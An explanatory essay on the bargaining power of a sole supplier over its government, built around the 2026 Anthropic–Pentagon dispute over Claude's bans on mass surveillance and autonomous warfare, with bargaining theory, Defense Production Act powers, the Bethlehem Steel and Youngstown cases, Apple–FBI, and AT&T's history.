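# When a Sole Supplier of Strategic Technology Can Set Conditions on Its Own Government

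## What leverage a sole supplier has, and what limits it

When a government depends on one private company for a technology it cannot quickly get elsewhere, can the company enforce its own limits on how the government uses it? In February 2026, the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) gave the AI developer Anthropic three days to drop its bans on using the language model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

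A *sole supplier* is the only company that can provide a technology of the quality the buyer needs within the time the buyer has. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the four US makers of the most capable ("frontier") models, so it had a choice of suppliers at that point. By February 2026, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, in good part because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest piece of the department's joint cloud program. A rival with an equally good model could not replace Anthropic until that model was working on those networks.

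### Four things a supplier can ask for

A sole supplier can ask for a higher price or for a market position, such as an exclusive contract or protection from competitors. It can insist on its right to leave, at the end of the contract or sooner. It can also set a *use condition*, a limit on what the buyer may do with the technology. Anthropic's two bans were use conditions.

A sole supplier can use its leverage to raise its price or strengthen its market position, which leaves the government with higher spending or less competition later. Conditions on how the government uses the technology are harder to settle by compromise because they affect who makes that decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that took the government's side, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.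 He objects when a vendor on which missions depend keeps control over lawful military uses.

A supplier's right to leave is often all that backs its conditions on use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's bans on certain uses of Claude as purely contractual. Unlike a supplier that can shut off its product, the company could not enforce them technically, and it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the department's systems if the department wanted another vendor.

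### One seller, one buyer

Economists call a market with a single seller and a single buyer a bilateral monopoly. Competition sets no price there, so the terms depend on bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard treatment. Measure each side's gain from the point at which the two do not cooperate at all. Then require three things of a settlement: no other available deal would leave both better off, removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing, and parties in symmetrical positions gain equally. Only one settlement meets all three, the one that maximizes the product

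(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is what each side gets from the deal and d what it gets without cooperation. If money measures the gains on both sides, each ends up with the same profit. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house that the seller values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. If both are equally patient, they will probably settle at £60,000.

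Later work showed that it is usually a mistake to set d in this formula equal to each party's *outside option*, meaning what it gets if it makes no deal and goes elsewhere. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derived Nash's result from a sequence of offers and counteroffers, in which either impatience or the risk of a breakdown pushes the parties to settle. In that setting, an outside option has no effect unless it beats what the party would get from the bargain anyway (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989). Suppose a second buyer offers £59,000 for the house. The seller cannot use the offer to get more than £60,000 from the first buyer, who knows that she would not take it. An offer of £63,000 would raise the price to £63,000. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this prediction in the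 laboratory and found that it did well against the older practice of putting outside options directly into Nash's formula.

The formula should use each side's payoff while the dispute lasts. In a wage dispute, that means what the union and the firm each live on during the strike. Muthoo's example is the British Coal Board, which built up a year's worth of coal under Margaret Thatcher before it faced the miners' union. The stockpile made it easier for the government to wait out a strike.

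A government facing a sole supplier has two separate weaknesses. The eventual substitute may be no better than the restricted service, which would make the threat to switch empty, and the government may be badly served while it waits for the substitute. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department had many other vendors to choose from. Nine days earlier, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had quoted an official who conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly, since the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. The two statements are compatible because Hegseth was talking about the eventual substitute and the official was talking about the months before it arrived.

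### Hold-up

Dependence of this sort often begins after the contract is signed. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explain why in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, using the example of a publisher who hires a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 to run, so he just breaks even. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can plead hard times and push the rate down to almost $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to switch customers. He loses up to $2,000 a day because he cannot recover his investment. This is *hold-up*, in which one side exploits an investment that the other has already sunk in the relationship.

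The owner of a printing press can also exploit a newspaper publisher. A publisher that can't quickly find another press loses heavily if printing stops, so the owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and ask for more money. Even an enforceable contract gives incomplete protection, because the publisher suffers losses while the lawsuit is under way. Klein and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary monopoly. The market for presses may be competitive, but one party still has power over the other because a particular installation is costly to undo.

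The Pentagon relied on a single AI supplier for its classified networks in early 2026, though that supplier was not a textbook monopolist. Four companies could build frontier models, but only one had done the work of getting onto those networks. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at a conference in Washington (Defense One, 2026). He added that classified systems take so much integration work that he could not simply turn on a few other models.

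Whether Anthropic *held up* the Pentagon is a separate question, because Klein and colleagues use the term for behavior that the other side did not anticipate and that breaches their agreement. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare had been in the Pentagon's version of the usage policy throughout, and it was the department that asked in the fall of 2025 for new wording allowing "all lawful uses." A buyer who knows of a limit before investing can weigh it, bargain over it or walk away. Limits that a supplier adds later, or reads more broadly than the buyer did, are harder to judge. There was some disagreement of this kind in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an order in which the appeals court notes a recent dispute over military operations that the department thought the existing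 policy permitted.

The supplier has sunk costs too. Anthropic had built dedicated models for national security users and gone through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret facility clearance. Much of that work has no other buyer, and the government can exploit this as the publisher exploited the press. In foreign investment, the shift of power toward the host state after the investor has built is called the obsolescing bargain.

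Buyers who fear hold-up spend money to avoid it. They keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having, hold larger stocks, sign longer contracts or buy the asset outright. A government usually funds or qualifies a second supplier, known as a second source, so that it does not depend on one. By this reasoning, some of the money is wasted on capacity the government hopes not to need, but having that capacity improves its bargaining position.

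### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. A supplier's restricted service is worth 90 a month to the state, net of its price. If the supply stops, the state falls back on a stopgap worth 50 a month. A rival's unrestricted service will be worth 100 a month once it is ready. The *replacement time* is how long the state needs to bring the rival's service into use.

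If the state refuses the condition and the supplier stops at once, the state loses 40 a month until the rival is ready and gains 10 a month from then on. If replacement takes 6 months, the state loses 240 and needs 24 months of the rival's better service to recover it. If replacement takes 36 months, it loses 1,440 and needs 144 months, or twelve years.

| Case | Loss during the changeover | Monthly gain afterwards | Months to recover the loss |
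|---|---|---|---|
| Rival worth 100, ready in 6 months | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| Rival worth 100, ready in 36 months | 1,440 | 10 | 144 |
| Rival worth 85, ready in 6 months | 240 | −5 | never |
| Rival worth 100, old supplier serves until it is ready | 0 | 10 | none needed |

With these values, each extra month of replacement time adds four months to the recovery time. Recovery takes even longer if the state discounts future benefits, perhaps because it expects the technology to age. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the state never recovers its loss from switching if replacement takes more than about 22 months, because the later gains are too small and too far off.

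The third row illustrates the outside option principle. A second source helps the state only if it is better than the restricted service. A rival worth 85 is not, so a state that cares only about these payoffs will accept the condition, and its threats to leave should not persuade anyone.

The last row matters most for a supplier that wants its limits to hold without doing harm. If it keeps serving the state during the changeover, the state gets 90 a month until it starts getting 100. The state then has no transition loss, so the supplier loses all its leverage from delay and keeps only its leverage from quality. If the rival is worth 85, the state has no reason to switch, however smooth the supplier makes the exit. Amodei's offers to help with the move gave up the leverage from delay and kept the leverage from quality. They are also the best answer to the charge that the company was holding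 the military to ransom.

Estimates of the real replacement time vary. Defense One's sources in February 2026 thought the military would need three months or more to regain a comparable tool on its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability. With the invented values above, a three-month replacement means a loss of 120, which takes a year to recover, and a twelve-month replacement means a loss of 480, which takes four years. Most of the work lay outside the model. Operators would have to rebuild the data feeds, rework real-time sharing with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, and check that the replacement behaved as expected. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. The government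 gave itself six months for the phase-out, so it did not in fact drop to the stopgap overnight.

### When the supplier holds out

The supplier's leverage also depends on what it stands to lose. A supplier that expects to lose the contract will hold out only if its condition is worth more to it than the profit it gives up plus any penalty the state can impose. Suppose the contract earns 30 a month after costs and the penalty would cost 20 a month. The supplier must then value its condition at more than 50 a month. A chance that the state will give way lowers that threshold, to 25 if the odds are even.

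The value of a condition to a company depends on what the company wants it to achieve. Refusal is enough to keep its own product out of a certain use, whatever the state does next, but does little to prevent that use altogether once a rival is ready to serve without the limit. Anthropic gave reasons of both sorts. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a point about one product, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale for which existing law was not written, which applies to any company's model.

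The penalties a state can impose on a supplier deserve more attention than bargaining theory usually gives them. Nash considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. Two firms negotiating over a press come close to meeting that condition, but a state can blacklist a supplier or, under some statutes, compel it to deliver. Hegseth threatened both in the February meeting. The two threats conflict as signals, because compulsion makes sense only for something the state badly needs. A buyer who threatens it reveals a good deal about how weak his alternatives are.

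A company deciding in February whether to hold out could have put almost any figure on the penalty. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Hegseth's directive also barred defense contractors from any business with the company, military or not. The formal designation that the appeals court considered was narrower, covering contractors' work for the department, and Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation. On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different statute, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Rehearing by the full court had not been decided by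 November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged it likely.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Suppose a supplier values its condition at 20 a month, and its service without the condition is worth 100 a month to the state. If the state threatens it with a loss of 50, the supplier drops the condition. But the condition reduces that value to the state by only 10, so both would do better to keep it in exchange for a price cut of between 10 and 20 than to drop it. If only the payoffs above mattered, such deals should be common. In the 2026 dispute, however, the parties exchanged draft contract language for three months and still failed to agree on two clauses.

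One reason for a state to refuse a supplier's condition is the precedent that accepting it would set. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have invited other suppliers to seek their own. Later that year Michael said, according to MeriTalk, that the whole industry had agreed to serve the department in the same way "except for one." Precedent can reverse the result in the example. Suppose four other contracts of the same size would acquire the same condition, at a cost of 10 a month each. Refusing then saves the state 40 a month from the first day, which exactly covers its loss on the stopgap, so the replacement time no longer matters, even at 36 months.

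Reputation can push the supplier the same way. The appeals court's April 8 order, in The Volokh Conspiracy, cites evidence that Anthropic had profited from its refusal, including Amodei's remark to employees that the company's app had risen to second place in the App Store. If customers reward the refusal, the supplier's net loss is smaller than the revenue it loses from the state. The same publicity makes it harder to back down. Muthoo, following the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how negotiators strengthen their position by stirring up a public that will punish concessions. The tactic favors whichever side would suffer more from backing down. When both sides use it and their positions conflict, they can end in a stalemate that neither wanted. Anthropic had said publicly that it could not "in good conscience" agree, and the president told his followers that no company would dictate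 how the military fights.

That last complaint is political, and a payoff of 90 or 100 doesn't capture it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes, without taking a side, that once a privately governed model matters enough strategically, officials come to see its safety limits as constraints on the state. An elected government that answers for its wars can object to such limits on principle, whether they are wise or foolish. The supplier can also defend them on principle, because it knows its product's failures better than the buyer does and will have helped cause whatever follows from those failures.

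A government often cannot tell whether a supplier's limit reflects a defect in the product or the owners' views, whereas Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave," but the company also held that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values." Muthoo notes that costly delay can make private information believable, as when a union proves its resolve by striking. Giving up a large contract shows that a company means what it says, but not which of its reasons mattered more. An official who suspects that the company acted on its values will be less inclined to defer to its technical judgment.

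Uncertainty about the supply itself may have mattered most to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports Michael's account that, in the weeks after the January raid in Venezuela, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether its model had been used. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation, and raised the concern with Hegseth. In the example, a 1-in-50 chance each month of a failure costing 1,000 cuts the value of the restricted service from 90 to 70. The state then gains by switching to the mediocre rival worth 85, and with a replacement time of 6 months it recovers its loss in 8. So a supplier's leverage depends heavily on whether the buyer believes the service will keep running. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon had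 deployed it, but the appeals court's April order pointed to the department's reliance on the company for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards.

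## What the US government can do when a supplier refuses

In the invented figures above, the state could either accept the supplier's condition or make do with a stopgap until a rival was ready. The US government has more choices because it has legal powers that no private buyer has. It can use a patented invention without the owner's consent, require suppliers to fill its orders first and, where Congress allows, take over a plant. Congress wrote most of these powers for physical goods, and they work less well when the government wants a supplier to change its product or keep working on it.

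### Buying elsewhere

The government's mildest response is to decline to renew a contract or to cancel it, as any customer can. Federal contracts normally let an agency end them at any time "for convenience." The agency then pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. Barring a company from future work requires separate legal authority, such as the two supply-chain statutes that the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic in 2026.

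The government can also pay someone to build an alternative. Its main tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title III of the Act lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, and the US Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress. Even when funding is available, it doesn't help the government during the months before the new supplier is ready.

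Other firms must also want the work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. The Pentagon could lose some of that goodwill if it treats one supplier harshly.

### Using an invention without permission

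Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a patent owner cannot stop the government from using an invention, or stop a contractor from making it with the government's authorization. The owner can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation." So if a supplier licenses a patented invention on condition that the military not use it in a certain way, the government can ignore the condition and compensate the supplier.

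But the section does not oblige anyone to hand over drawings, reveal trade secrets or train a competitor's staff. A government without its own satellite network or frontier AI model mostly lacks things of this kind, namely the working hardware, the engineers, or the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run).

Contract law gives a use condition little protection once the government has the product on its own computers. If officials break the agreed limit, the supplier can claim damages and stop further service, but courts do not generally order the United States to perform a contract. Anthropic could not enforce its bans technically, so they depended on officials keeping their word and on the company's freedom to withhold updates and support. It would lose that freedom if the government compelled the company to provide them.

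### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the DPA contains the government's main power to compel a supplier. Under the US Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of all others. Agencies do this through *rated orders*, which are marked to show their priority. If a chipmaker has promised its next 1,000 processors to a bank and the Army places a rated order for 400, the Army gets the first 400. The Army still pays, and the Act protects the chipmaker from liability to the bank for the delay. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

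A company must accept every rated order "with certain exceptions," according to *Government's Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2021). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two relevant exceptions. A company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and it may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Both exceptions apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the executive branch can remove them.

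The same section of the Act lets the president decide who gets scarce goods, services or the use of facilities, and on what terms, if he thinks national defense requires it. The government used this allocation power in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Priority orders, by contrast, are routine in defense buying, including for software.

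According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute ties these findings to controlling a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so an order to one company might not need them.

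The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a further extension to September 30, 2026. The stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) then moved the date to December 11, 2026. Four sections have no expiry date, but the priority and allocation powers do. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act to 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. The president declares national emergencies himself, which would weaken the new limit on his powers.

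### Seizure

The government's most extreme option is to take over a business and run it, as it did with the telephone system in 1918. The Supreme Court has dealt with this power in two wartime cases. In the earlier one, *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), no seizure had taken place.

During the First World War, the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government body, urgently needed merchant ships. Bethlehem, one of the largest shipbuilders, insisted on contracts that paid its costs, a fixed fee and a bonus of half the amount by which actual costs fell below an agreed estimate. The estimates were generous, and Bethlehem made about $24 million, or some 22 percent of the cost of the work. The government later asked the courts to free it from the bonuses, arguing that the profits were unconscionable and that its negotiators had signed under duress because the country was at war and needed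 Bethlehem's yards.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, rejected the plea. In 1917 Congress had authorized the president to commandeer shipyards in return for just compensation, and he had delegated that power to the Fleet Corporation. Its officials could have taken the yards if they thought the terms extortionate. Since they chose to sign, the government had to pay. Black would not treat the United States at war as a "helpless suppliant" of a private company, and he added that Congress could legislate if the country needed protection from war profiteers.

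In bargaining terms, the Court held that a party with an outside option cannot claim that it had no choice. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected in dissent that commandeering was no real alternative, because the government needed Bethlehem's managers as well as its docks and could not risk disrupting production in the middle of a war. Frankfurter described the bargaining more accurately, since an option that takes months to use is little help to a buyer who needs ships now. But Black's majority opinion is the law, so a government that accepts a sole supplier's conditions will struggle to escape them later by pleading necessity, at least if it could have compelled the supplier and chose not to.

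*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) concerned an actual seizure. In April 1952, with US troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike over wages. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled 6–3 against the president. Black, again writing for the Court, reasoned that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized the seizure and that the president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep production going.

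The DPA of that time allowed the government to requisition some property, but the administration told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. Congress's position mattered most to Justice Robert Jackson, whose concurring opinion later courts have treated as the standard guide to presidential power. He wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. He placed Truman's seizure in the weakest category. The strike went ahead after the ruling and lasted about seven weeks.

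Congress let the requisition title of the DPA expire in 1953. A narrower power survives in section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* lists among the legal bases for priority orders. If a company refuses a mandatory order for articles or materials for the armed forces, the president may take possession of its plant, with fair compensation. Steel and steel mills clearly fit the terms of the law, but it is doubtful whether an AI model counts as an "article" or a data center as a "plant." Frankfurter's objection would also apply, since the government would have the machines without the people who know how to improve the model.

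### Apple and the FBI

In 2016 the courts considered whether the government can make a company write software. The FBI had the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to create software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

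Apple refused and asked the court to withdraw the order. It argued that Congress had never authorized the government to compel a company to help in this way, that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked, and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech under the First Amendment. The government replied that the order covered one phone and that Apple could easily do the work. The day before the March hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. The method worked, so the government no longer needed Apple's help and dropped the case. The court never decided whether the government could have compelled Apple to comply.

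A magistrate judge in New York did rule on a similar request, in a drug case, and refused it, saying the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." The decision did not bind other courts. It is also an imperfect guide to the DPA because, as Rozenshtein points out, the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas Congress passed the DPA expressly to direct private industry.

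### Can the DPA reach an AI model's limits?

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) in February 2026, he could have been making either of two quite different demands. One was to supply Claude without the company's contractual limits on use, and the other was to retrain the model to remove restraints built in by training.

The government has a respectable case for the milder demand, that Anthropic drop its usage policy. The model would keep the same weights and abilities, so the government would be asking for an existing product on different terms. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the president set conditions, and its wording is broad enough for the government to argue that he may set aside a supplier's limits on use. Anthropic could not easily argue that AI lies outside the DPA, because the Biden administration had already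 used the law's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service. It offers no customer Claude without them, so the government would be ordering something the company does not supply. If the limits are instead terms of sale, they are regularly established ones, and a supplier may reject a rated order from a buyer who refuses to meet them. The allocation power also fits poorly, because it grew out of the need to share scarce goods, and exempting one customer from a usage policy does not reduce the supply for others. The government would also have to explain why Claude was indispensable when Hegseth had told the company that his department had other vendors.

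Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect clear words from Congress before accepting that the executive has a sweeping new power. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. A legal expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had ever used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government on this question, though he cites another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who considered neither side's case "a slam dunk." The clause is broad, but the government has used it lightly for seventy years, so courts have little reason to read it as a power to rewrite a seller's terms.

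Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Some federal agencies have also taken the view that they can make companies accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had meant that, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law." A retrained Claude looks like a new product that conflicts with what its maker set out to build, which makes the case similar to Apple's.

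Ordering a developer to retrain its model also raises a free-speech question. If the developer's choices about how the model responds are editorial, the order compels the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. A practical obstacle is that the priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president could use it to direct the company but not to keep its engineers from resigning.

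Given the criminal penalties, a company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. The threat of an order can also be enough, because "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage," as Baker writes. The threat did not work against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of excluding the company as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the rules for military AI than have them settled under the DPA, a production statute from the Korean War.

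## The Bell telephone monopoly and Bell Labs

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) dominated the US telephone business for most of the twentieth century. Its group of companies, the Bell System, included local telephone companies across the country, a long-distance division, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research arm Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs. The government relied on the Bell System for communications and later for weapons work, but it also took over AT&T's network once and sued twice to break the company up. In its dealings with the government, AT&T mainly sought to keep the Bell System together under private ownership.

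### The Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T faced its first serious competition in 1894, and by 1907 its share of US telephones had fallen to about half. The bankers who took control that year made Theodore Vail president. He stopped fighting the independent telephone companies on price and began buying them or agreeing to divide territory with them. Vail wanted a single, privately owned national system, and he dropped AT&T's long-standing opposition to rate regulation to make that acceptable.

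By 1913 two parts of the government threatened his plan. The Justice Department had begun to treat the purchases as a campaign to restore the monopoly. The Post Office wanted to own the wires, and in December Postmaster General Albert Burleson disclosed that it had been studying their purchase since June.

That month Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, offered the attorney general a settlement. AT&T would stop buying directly competing telephone companies and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. It would also sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, roughly 30 percent according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Wilson wrote to his attorney general that it was "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered these changes (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

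Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T kept every telephone company it had already bought. Janson and Yoo (2013) write in *The Wires Go to War* that the settlement also turned President Wilson's attention away from government ownership. Many historians have called the commitment ineffective because AT&T could still buy companies it did not compete with. Janson and Yoo think it slowed the return of monopoly more than its critics believe. On either view, AT&T gave up some growth and a telegraph business to avoid a breakup or a forced sale. The government's need for AT&T's services had little to do with the result, since the company was the one under threat.

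### The takeover of 1918

The government nationalized the telephone and telegraph systems anyway, for a year. In the summer of 1918, fifteen months after the United States entered the First World War, the administration asked Congress for power to take them over. Burleson argued that the government had to keep spies off the wires and prevent a strike from paralyzing them. Telegraph operators were threatening the strike, and AT&T had not refused the government anything. The House approved the measure by 222 votes to 4, and the government took control on July 31.

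It is unclear whether AT&T opposed the takeover. According to company legend, Vail suggested it to President Wilson, but Kingsbury later testified that he had tried to get into the congressional hearings and been turned away. Vail told two colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. When he met Burleson to discuss compensation, he said only, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied."

The Post Office had no staff who could run a telephone network. Burleson therefore ordered every employee to stay in place and report to the same superiors as before, and from January 1919 a board of industry executives managed operations. The contract he approved in October 1918 was generous:

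- The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of $8 a share.
- It paid the company's taxes and covered any losses.
- It allowed 5.72 percent for depreciation, which Janson and Yoo call fairly generous.
- It preserved the 4.5 percent fee that the local Bell companies paid to the parent's long-distance arm.

Burleson also raised prices. He introduced an installation charge of $5 to $15, which AT&T had long wanted, and cut it to $3.50 after the armistice. He raised long-distance rates by 20 percent, then raised local rates. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) estimates that the Bell System's local revenue rose by about 14 percent, and notes that the company would have needed a huge effort to win such increases state by state. Ten states obtained injunctions, but the Supreme Court overturned them in June 1919. The system still lost money, so the Treasury paid AT&T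 $9.2 million, equal to 13 percent of its other income for 1919. AT&T had waived a further $4 million to speed the settlement.

These terms seem to reflect both AT&T's great leverage and the fact that Burleson already wanted much of what Vail wanted. Burleson controlled the property but could not operate it without AT&T's managers, the difficulty Justice Frankfurter would describe in the Bethlehem Steel case a generation later. But Burleson also believed in a single national system, called competition between telephone companies "pernicious," and approved 34 mergers of competing operations during the year. AT&T might have had to bargain much harder with an official who favored competition.

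Burleson treated a company that resisted him quite differently. He wanted to operate the transatlantic telegraph cables of the Commercial Cable Company and Western Union as one system. Clarence Mackay, who headed Commercial Cable, refused in December 1918. Burleson transferred management of the company's cables to Western Union. When the resistance continued, he removed Commercial Cable's officers and directors from control and put a member of his operating board in charge. Western Union knew how to run cables, so the government had a substitute for Mackay's managers, but it had no comparable substitute for the managers of the Bell System.

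Burleson hoped to keep the wires under government control after the war, but the rate increases had angered the public and telephone operators in New England had gone on strike. The end of the fighting had also removed the military argument for government control. In May 1919 Vail and the head of the independent companies' association asked Congress to return their property. The government did so at the end of July, and by then AT&T had higher rates and fewer competitors than before the takeover.

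### Sandia

On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing the manufacture and sale of telephone equipment. Western Electric sold mainly to its sister companies, and the government wanted the court to separate it from AT&T. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* says the department also wanted to split Western Electric into three firms. Four months later, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked AT&T to run one of the commission's laboratories.

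The Sandia Laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, had grown out of the unit that assembled the first atomic bombs. In 1946 and 1947, visiting officials were shocked to learn that the "substantial stockpile" of bombs they had assumed was ready did not exist. The commission needed an organization that could turn a scientific device into a weapon soldiers could use, and then manufacture it.

The University of California managed Sandia as an offshoot of its Los Alamos laboratory and wanted to stop. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, reports the regents' position that an academic institution should not be associated with ordnance work in peacetime. The university was a supplier that objected on principle to a military use, but it asked only to be released and did not try to limit what the government did with the weapons. It was still running Sandia in July 1949, when the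 new managers arrived to plan the handover, so it gave up any leverage from delay, and its objection had no effect on the weapons program. Many of the Los Alamos scientists also wanted the change because they thought Sandia needed commercial management.

The commission considered several firms and chose AT&T because it combined Bell Labs' research with Western Electric's factories. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, drafted letters for President Truman to sign. On May 13, 1949, Truman (1949) told AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that he had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest."

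Wilson saw at once that the government wanted AT&T for the job because its research, manufacturing and operations worked together under one owner, yet the Justice Department was suing to end that arrangement. When Lilienthal and two colleagues visited him at home on Memorial Day, Wilson asked for an assurance that the Sandia contract would not be held against the company in court. A week later, senior Justice Department officials told the commission's lawyers that they saw no antitrust reason to withhold the contract. Wilson then asked for a formal record that the government had approached AT&T, a statement he could show shareholders, and confirmation that Truman personally understood his concern about the lawsuit.

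Lilienthal spoke to Truman and reported back. According to Wilson's note of the conversation, Truman thought neither side needed to worry, and Lilienthal hinted that the Justice Department had no plan to press the case. AT&T formally accepted on July 1, 1949.

Wilson also insisted that AT&T take no profit or fee, partly to protect its reputation. The chemical company DuPont had suffered for years from the charge that it was a "merchant of death" growing rich on war, and AT&T did not want the same trouble over atomic bombs. Taking no money also meant that AT&T could later present itself as a public servant whose organization deserved protection.

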